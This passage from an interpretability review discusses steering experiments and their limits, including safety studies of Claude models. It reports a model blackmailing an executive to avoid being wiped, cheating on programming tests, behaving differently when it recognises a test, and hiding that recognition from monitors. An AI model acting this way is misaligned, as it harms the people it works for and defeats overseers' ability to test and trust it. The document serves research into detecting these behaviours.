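The natural value moved the rate by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The extreme value moved it by 12 points, and the published steering moved it by 46. The reading at that token was about the same in both experiments, so much of the published effect must come from also editing the later tokens.

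Exchanging values between matched prompts gave similarly small effects. Installing the unknown-entity feature reproduced 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. These estimates, from 148 pairs, are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature may account for none of the contrast or as much as a third, but probably not most of it. The effects are small partly because the feature's value differed by only 4.6 on average between the two kinds of prompt, whereas the published steering raises it by about 113.

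The known-entity feature failed a different test. Over 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The activation at that layer and token therefore contained the information that helped the model, but this feature did not carry it.

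Low scores could also mean that the test cannot detect an effect, so Che and Li ran a positive control. They computed a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting its reading to the average for the refusal prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points. A single edit within the natural range can therefore have a large effect. However, the control edited the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and changing a response may be easier there than at the name of an entity.

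### Opposite results in two models

The model may represent how familiar an entity is along a direction other than the published features. To check, Che and Li computed differences of means in Gemma and Llama. They also tested 147 features, spread over six layers of the small model Pythia 70M, that other researchers had linked to grammatical agreement. A model shows this agreement when it prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

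| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Difference of means, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The Llama direction looks like a redundant part of an OR circuit, because an installed value nearly reproduces the behaviour, while the behaviour barely depends on the direction at that token. The installed values all came from real prompts, so the effect does not need an extreme reading, unlike Z's effect in the earlier circuit. But rescue should also work well for a redundant part, and restoring this direction recovered only a quarter of what the earlier edit had removed.

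The Gemma direction looks more like part of an AND circuit, since removing it eliminated much of the contrast but installing it reproduced little. Its low rescue score suggests that the earlier edit reduced declining mostly through changes other than the one to this direction.

Che and Li point out that self-repair in later layers could make these directions look less important than they are. Self-repair would lower the removal and rescue scores but not the installation score, so a low score for use is weaker evidence than a high one.

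The agreement features are an example of a strong result, but the comparison with the entity directions is uneven. The agreement set covers six layers, so it leaves fewer alternative routes than one direction at one layer. Its paired prompts are also almost identical, whereas a known and an unknown film differ in many ways besides familiarity.

A weak removal score can also mean that the researcher removed the wrong direction. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied how a model answers questions about the time between calendar dates. A simple classifier could read the day of the year from the activations almost perfectly, yet deleting the direction it used had no effect on the answers. At the same layer, deleting four directions they had found by another method destroyed the model's performance.

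### How and where researchers write the value

A complete description of an edit states how a feature was set to a value such as 12, as well as the value itself. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which reads the features' values from an activation, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. Researchers can change a feature's value by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, but the encoder and decoder do not match exactly, so the encoder's reading may not change by the amount added. In Gemma, adding one unit of the unknown-entity direction raises the reading by only about 0.28, so the researchers had to add about 3.5 units for every unit they wanted.

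The mismatch is harder to correct with 147 overlapping features. Che and Li compared the plain decoder method with one that searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder return exactly the requested values.

| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Exact encoder readings | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The more accurate method reproduced the behaviour less well. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce exactly the intended encoder output and still leave the residual stream further from its natural state. A researcher who used only the exact method would have concluded that little more than half of the earlier edit's effect passed through these features.

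The choice of tokens and layers matters even more. In the refusal control, the researchers tried three ways of stopping refusals, using the same direction and the same 100 prompts each time.

| Edit | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|
| Reading set to the average for answered prompts, one layer and token | −6 |
| Reading set to zero, one layer and token | −5 |
| Direction deleted at every layer and token | −45 |

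Setting the reading to zero at a single place had almost the same effect as setting it to a natural value. The last edit therefore probably had a much larger effect because it covered more places. Installing the direction at that single place had raised refusals by 29 points, so adding it at one token can be enough to start a refusal even when removing it there does little to stop one. The Llama direction's removal score of 0.07 also comes from an edit at one token, and deleting that direction everywhere might have had a much larger effect.

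### A natural value in an unnatural state

Che and Li also concede that a feature can have a natural value while the activation as a whole is in a state that no prompt produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead a researcher with a network of three hidden units. The network receives a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

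y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, and Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose a researcher tries to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5 by exchanging values along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the ignored unit with the dormant one.

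| Run | h | Reading along v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 3.54 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the reading from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 3.54 | 5 |

The exchange works perfectly. The network produces the installed reading of 3.54 on a real input, so the reading passes any check of the natural range. Yet h₃, the unit that normally carries the number, still holds 1. The reading along v differs between the two inputs only because of h₁, and installing the new reading activates h₂, which had never been active.

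The same thing can happen in language models. In one test, GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had traced this ability to certain attention heads. Some record the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that position to pick the other name. An MLP between them contributes almost nothing.

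Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the position of the names, inside this MLP and in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) that adjusts a direction until exchanging values along it changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Figures above 100 per cent mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the exchange.

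| What the researchers exchanged | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the next step of the computation. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers but outputs only 768, so a direction inside it can have a large disconnected part. In the residual stream, exchanging the direction, only its connected part, or the whole activation gave similar results, as one would expect if the model uses the direction. Inside the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect of exchanging the direction.

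Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such results are illusions. They applied the same check to h₃ in the three-unit network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, exchanging a 5 for a 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so using the check would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion too. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because exchanging the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases.

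The objection shows that a direction may still be in use even if its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. But Makelov and colleagues have stronger evidence from replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction inside the MLP that changed the model's preference, and the effect was even larger than before. Because the search also succeeds in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in the trained layer is not evidence that the layer takes part in the task.

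They advise making exchanges in the residual stream, where no information about a token can bypass the edit. Che and Li did so, and they tested directions that others had published or that came from a difference of means, instead of searching for directions that change the behaviour. In the three-unit network, a difference of means could not have produced v, because h₂ never varies. Neither precaution ensures that the edited activations are natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) addresses this more directly by modifying a training objective so that activations stay closer to the natural distribution after an exchange.

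### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

Researchers have also used successful edits to confirm where a model stores a fact. Causal tracing, a form of installation, locates the fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The researcher then copies in clean activations from a few neighbouring layers to see which of them restore the answer.

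*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer hardly helps predict whether editing that layer will overwrite the fact. The study used ROME, which replaces a fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP, on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had completed correctly. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

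ROME's average success scores were above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

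They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can override what the model has gathered along the way. Makelov and colleagues suggest more specifically that the edit may work through a dormant pathway in whichever MLP the researcher changes. They approximated ROME's edits in another model with changes along single directions, and these changes lost almost all their effect when they removed the disconnected part of each direction.

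Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the activations carry a fact. They think editing shows where a change can alter the answer, and that a successful edit does not confirm a claim about where the fact is carried. They tested short factual prompts in two fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently.

### A "truth" subspace that holds the model's own prediction

An exchange can also succeed along directions that the model does use, even when the researcher is wrong about what they represent. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, applies distributed alignment search to three chat models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. The search found a subspace (a small set of directions) in which exchanging values could turn wrong judgements into right ones. A researcher could easily have mistaken this subspace for the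 model's representation of arithmetic truth.

On new examples, a classifier that used the subspace to identify the true answer did no better than chance, while one that used it to identify the model's own prediction was always right. The truth and the prediction can be told apart only on problems the model gets wrong, because otherwise they are the same. If a model judges 100 statements and gets 50 wrong, a feature that always matches its prediction will match the truth on only 50 of them, which is chance level.

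Asking the models to reason step by step made their answers more accurate because the reasoning bypassed the subspace. A developer who monitored this "truth" feature to check for honesty would learn what the model was about to answer, which the answer itself would soon reveal.

### An edit that the model carries into its next step

Researchers can test what an edited value represents by checking whether later steps use it as that meaning requires. Shih and colleagues did this with a task in which they knew exactly what the next step should be. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One version of the task uses the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters (i × j = k, but j × i = −k). Reordering the moves can change the sign of the result but not its letter, so the model has to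 keep track of the sign.

The researchers gave the model a correct record up to some state, such as k. They then shifted the layer 12 activation at the sign token by the average difference between the two signs, so that the activation corresponded to −k while the text still showed k. If the model computes from the edited value, its next state depends predictably on the next move.

| Next move | Correct next state from k | Correct next state from −k |
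|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | −j | j |
| Multiply by j | i | −i |

An edit that changes the stored state should make the model write a plus after the first move and a minus after the second, whereas an edit that only pushed the model towards writing a minus sign would produce a minus after both.

The model's next sign matched the edited state in 80 per cent of cases with the quaternions and 91 per cent with a second system of moves, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in the activation from a real record whose next sign conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move in 80 and 90 per cent of cases, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer. Shih and colleagues call the edited component a register, after the slots where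 a processor holds the values it is working on.

A value can be readable from a model that does not compute with it. A classifier could read the current sign perfectly from two other versions of the model, one with no extra training and one trained only on final answers, because the sign was a token in the text. Editing the sign, however, left their next sign at chance. Only the model trained to write out each state had learned to compute from it. The main result also held in a Mistral model, at 93 and 94 per cent.

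This is better evidence that the model uses the state than a changed answer would be, because the predicted result of a single edit is different for every possible next move. But the test requires knowing the rule in advance, and nobody can write down a table of correct next states for sycophancy or refusal. The training in these experiments had also encouraged the model to keep its state at that token.

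### Function vectors at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested whether an established kind of steering works in the same way. A function vector is meant to make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, without being shown how. Researchers build it as follows:

1. Write prompts with ten examples of the task, such as "dog" with "perro", followed by a new word.
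2. Make a shuffled copy of each prompt in which the answers belong to the wrong words.
3. Find the attention heads whose average output on correct prompts does most to restore the right answer on shuffled ones.
4. Combine these average outputs into one vector, and add a multiple of it at the last token of a shuffled prompt.

If the vector recreates the state that a correct prompt produces, copying in the real activation from that prompt should also work, and so should a vector of natural size. The table shows how far each edit shifted the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 equals the shift produced by copying in the correct prompt's last-token activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

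| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, it had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect there was not specific to the task.

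These results show that the vector does not restore a natural state where the researchers add it. They are weaker evidence on whether the model uses something similar elsewhere. The heads that supply the vector all lie in later layers than the one where the researchers added it, so the model may not yet have computed the task at that point. The real activation also failed there, which suggests the same. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be represented at other tokens, in other layers or across several activations. They also studied only one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks.

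To test whether the model turned the vector into a natural state in later layers, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into such a state, the effect would have remained after the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors had also begun to affect the answer.

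In the model trained on quaternions, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the 80 per cent for editing the register. But the function vector was more than twice as long as the register edit, and at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the register's directions. Later layers might still convert the function vector into a register value, which these measurements would not detect.

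## Steering experiments in safety assessments of advanced models

AI developers use steering in their most capable models to study features such as desperation or a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike Shih and colleagues, they have no known rule against which to check an edited value, yet their conclusions affect how much they trust their own safety tests.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

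Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without using the word or a direct synonym. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed from each vector the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

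The last step guards against the kind of mixed direction that Dang and Ngo found, where a vector for anger mostly promoted closing quotation marks. The "angry" vector in Claude most strongly promotes words such as "anger" and "rage", and the "desperate" vector promotes "urgent" and "bankrupt". The readings also respond to meaning. The "afraid" reading rose when a user reported taking a larger, more dangerous dose of a painkiller, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

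To test whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into a chess-style rating for each activity. Activities with a higher "blissful" reading tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.71). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's readings and the unsteered ratings predicted how steering with that vector would change the ratings (correlation 0.85). Newsome and colleagues had similarly used each site's natural tuning to predict the effect of stimulating it.

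But these edits were large. At the strength used, 0.5, the added vector was half as long as the average activation. Unedited "blissful" readings on the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like the readings the study gives for emotional prompts, the edit was about nine times as large as the whole range. Adding "blissful" also changed how the model described the activities. At a strength of 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 its description no longer mentioned fraud. The steered model may therefore have been rating a different activity rather than liking the same one more.

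### Blackmail and cheating on programming tests

The safety experiments used much weaker edits, with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that the company will wipe it within minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed the executive.

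The researchers first recorded the vectors' readings without steering, in six versions of the scenario with 50 runs each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings, even before the model began its answer. The researchers then steered with each vector. The table gives the blackmail rate in one version.

| Vector | Subtracted, strength 0.05 | No steering | Added, strength 0.05 |
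|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), presents the 22 per cent blackmail rate as a rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper gives it for this version alone. Adding "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent. If it never prevented blackmail, Pearl's probability of sufficiency is (0.72 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22) = 0.64.

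Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions do not always lead to worse behaviour. Vectors for emotions that a character has reason to feel but does not show had modest or insignificant effects. These results make it less likely that the effects come from a general disturbance to the model, but they do not replace an equal-norm control. The opposite effects of the "desperate" and "calm" vectors are not independent results, because the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely.

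It is less clear whose desperation matters. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, and the "desperate" reading first rose sharply when the model processed the executive's plea to keep the affair secret. The researchers steered throughout the evaluation. If that included the emails, adding the vector could have made the executive seem more desperate, and so easier to blackmail, as well as making Alex's position seem more urgent. In its reasoning during one steered run, the model listed the executive's desperation to hide the affair as an advantage of making the threat. Steering only while the model writes about its own situation would help separate the two explanations.

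The reward-hacking experiments avoid this problem because they have no blackmail victim. Reward hacking here means passing a programming test by a trick that defeats the test's purpose. In one task, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula could pass the tests but would fail on ordinary lists. Over seven tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent as the steering strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent over the same range. The pattern was fairly consistent across the tasks.

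### Subtracting a vector is not deleting it

The "desperate" vector seems to pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity, since adding it increased blackmail and steering away from it stopped blackmail. But unlike ablation, steering away subtracts a fixed amount, however high the "desperate" reading is. If the average activation has length 100, for example, steering at −0.05 times that length subtracts 5. A reading of 3 in runs that end in blackmail would fall to −2, and a reading of 1 in runs that do not would fall to −4.

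| Edit | Reading in a run with blackmail | Reading in a run without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Subtraction at 0.05 | −2 | −4 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Removal, using the value from the other run | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the vector pushes both readings below any in the unedited runs. A negative reading is also not the same as an absence of desperation, because the vector measures how stories about desperation differ from stories about other emotions. The vector makes words such as "pleased" and "enjoying" less likely, so subtracting it makes them more likely. Similarly, when Sofroniew and colleagues steered against sadness, a character whose grandmother had just died told a friend, "I'm really excited about this."

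The fall from 22 per cent to zero therefore has two possible explanations. The edit may have removed desperation that the blackmail depended on, or it may have introduced something like contentment, which inhibits blackmail whatever its cause. In the second case, the result would be evidence that the introduced state is sufficient to inhibit blackmail, but would not show that ordinary blackmail depends on desperation.

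Small subtractions are more informative than large ones. If blackmail falls when the "desperate" reading is lowered only from its typical value when the model blackmails to its typical value when it refrains, the result is close to the removal test that Che and Li use. The study reports the readings in standard deviations from their average over more than 6,000 transcripts, which helps researchers keep the subtraction within the readings' natural range.

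### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Anthropic tries to detect this by suppressing the relevant representations and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, covers such experiments in honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and in longer audit conversations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and responded to the emails in a blackmail test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that Anthropic steered with sparse-autoencoder features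 of this kind and with vectors from contrasting prompts that presented a scenario as either fictional or real. When steered, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, the blogger akulakov describes a small but consistent effect, in which the model cooperated more with misuse and was somewhat more deceptive. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but that this awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

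Suppression experiments seek necessity evidence by checking whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. If the model behaves worse after the edit, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But the edit could also have weakened good behaviour directly, which would make it a "fat-handed" intervention in Woodward's terms. A feature for suspicious content might help a model notice that a real user is trying to misuse it, and a feature for AI safety might represent reasons for behaving safely. Subtracting either could make the model more cooperative with misuse even if it never considered whether it was in a test.

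An equal-norm control with random vectors would not rule out the possibility that the edit does more than remove the model's recognition of a test. A better control would subtract features for suspicion or ethics that have nothing to do with tests. Researchers could also apply the original edit to conversations that the model already treats as real. If the model's behaviour gets worse there too, the edit has some other effect.

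A negative result is also hard to interpret, because the model may recognise the test in another way. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use, and chose 200 that the models had confidently classified as tests. Subtracting a steering vector changed 27 per cent of these classifications on average, rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording changed 48 per cent, and doing both changed 71 per cent. If the two methods worked independently, doing both would change about 62 per cent (1 − 0.73 × 0.52). The excess suggests that on some prompts either cue alone was enough for the models to classify the prompt as a test, as in an OR circuit. The experiment measured only how the models classified prompts, not whether they behaved differently.

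A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a fall in mentions does not show that steering has suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being tested.

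### Making models mention the test

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau examined the link between open models' internal awareness of being tested and their mentions of it. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or real use. In each of six models, the reading from the best layer ranked a test question as more test-like than a real user's message over 70 per cent of the time. But the readings hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

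Steering could still make models talk about being tested. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). Without steering, at least 94 per cent of answers scored 0. Steering towards the test side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. In Qwen3 32B, the effect was irregular, and many combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers.

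These are the largest effects from a search over many layers and strengths, and the strongest edits had as large a norm as the activations. They show that the direction can make some models talk about tests, but not that it makes them behave more safely. The reverse experiment, steering towards real use, could lower the score only slightly because it was already close to zero.

### A hidden marker of awareness

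Donnelly and colleagues found a way to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it. They built a model organism, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study, by training Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

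The researchers then tried to change how often the symbol appeared by adding a sentence to the system prompt or by steering. They derived the steering vector from contrasting prompts and added it at six layers, scaled to 10 to 12 per cent of the activation's length at each. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the symbol for four sets of prompts.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards a test | Steered towards real use |
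|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |

On the harmful requests, the sentence was much more effective than the vector at producing the symbol. On the general knowledge questions, steering towards real use removed few of the symbols, but a sentence telling the model that it was not in a test removed almost all of them. Steering therefore had little effect because it failed to remove the model's recognition of the test. A researcher with only the steering result might have concluded that the symbol did not depend on that recognition.

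The wording of the sentence mattered too. When it described the interaction as deployment (ordinary use) instead of denying that it was a test, the symbol still appeared on 98.3 per cent of the general knowledge questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be tested while in deployment. The steering vector also contrasts deployment with testing, which may be one reason it was so ineffective on these questions.

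The results depend on an artificial behaviour, because training had linked the symbol to beliefs about testing. Evidence on natural behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review some studies in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

### The same direction at different stages of training

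The effect of a vector can change during training even if the vector barely changes. Heidari and colleagues examined four versions of each Olmo3 model: the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and versions after training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on reasoning. In the three later versions, the directions for evaluation awareness were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

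In the 7B model, the peak effect of steering grew with each training stage. In the 32B model, it was greatest in the base version, fell after training on example answers, and rose again after training on reasoning. Since the directions in the later versions were almost the same, the differences in effect between those versions probably come from how the rest of the model responds to the vector. A developer who checked only that the direction was still present would have missed these differences.

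The blackmail results come from an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, not the released model. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings in the base model and the final one, and found that training had raised readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "enthusiastic" and "playful". They assumed the vectors kept their meaning, which is reasonable because the changes were so consistent. But a reading measures how active a feature is, not how strongly it affects behaviour. To know how much "desperate" influences the released model, researchers would have to steer that model in a scenario it does not recognise as a test.

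### Which evidence each decision needs

A developer deciding whether to suppress a behaviour by steering mainly needs evidence that the edit reduces the behaviour in the version to be released, on the kinds of input it will receive. Whether the model normally uses the feature matters less, as does whether steering pushes activations outside their normal range, provided the model still works well. Side effects matter a great deal. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but also made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from it made Claude harsher.

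The developer also has to measure the right outcome. At high strengths, adding the "angry" vector reduced blackmail partly because the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage but was not better behaviour. If someone might deliberately try to restore a suppressed behaviour, the developer needs to search for other ways to produce it, as Cui and colleagues did.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest watching for spikes in features such as "desperate" as an early warning. This works only if the bad behaviour rarely occurs when the reading is low, and adding the vector cannot test that. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, and the model then reasoned confidently, with few moral reservations. If a similar state can arise without steering, a monitor for desperation might miss it. Developers should therefore produce the behaviour in as many ways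 as they can, preferably with ordinary prompts, and check whether the reading rises each time.

Donnelly and colleagues show that success at steering can be a poor predictor of success at monitoring. Across four sets of prompts, the vector that steered their model best had a median performance no better than chance at predicting whether the symbol would appear. They also tested nine other directions and two other families of methods for reading activations, and none was reliable. The monitors were built on the original model, so they had no information about what the symbol meant.

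Monitoring a model's text alone can miss internal states that affect its behaviour. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more on the programming tasks, sometimes with reasoning that showed no sign of desperation. This is a reason to look inside the model as well, but the evidence comes from steered runs and does not show how often hidden desperation leads to cheating in ordinary use.

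Explaining an incident is the most demanding of the three because it requires finding what caused one particular action. Suppose a model has blackmailed someone and its "desperate" reading was high. Showing that steering with the "desperate" vector can produce blackmail makes desperation a plausible cause, but the model might have done the same without it. Investigators need to restore the conversation to the point before the decision, lower the reading to a value typical of runs without blackmail, and see what the model does.

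A single replay is not enough unless the program reuses the same random numbers when it picks tokens. In the scenario with a 22 per cent rate of blackmail, an unedited replay would avoid blackmail 78 per cent of the time, so the behaviour could easily disappear even without the edit. Investigators can compare rates over many replays. If 60 of 100 unedited replays ended in blackmail and only 15 of 100 edited ones did, and lowering the reading never caused blackmail, Pearl's probability of necessity would be (60 − 15)/60 = 0.75.

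Anthropic reports, from its interpretability analyses, that Mythos 5 is aware while carrying out some reckless or destructive actions that they are transgressive. Activity in a relevant feature during such an action could support this kind of claim. To find out whether the awareness made the action less likely, more likely or neither, investigators would have to change the feature and replay the action.
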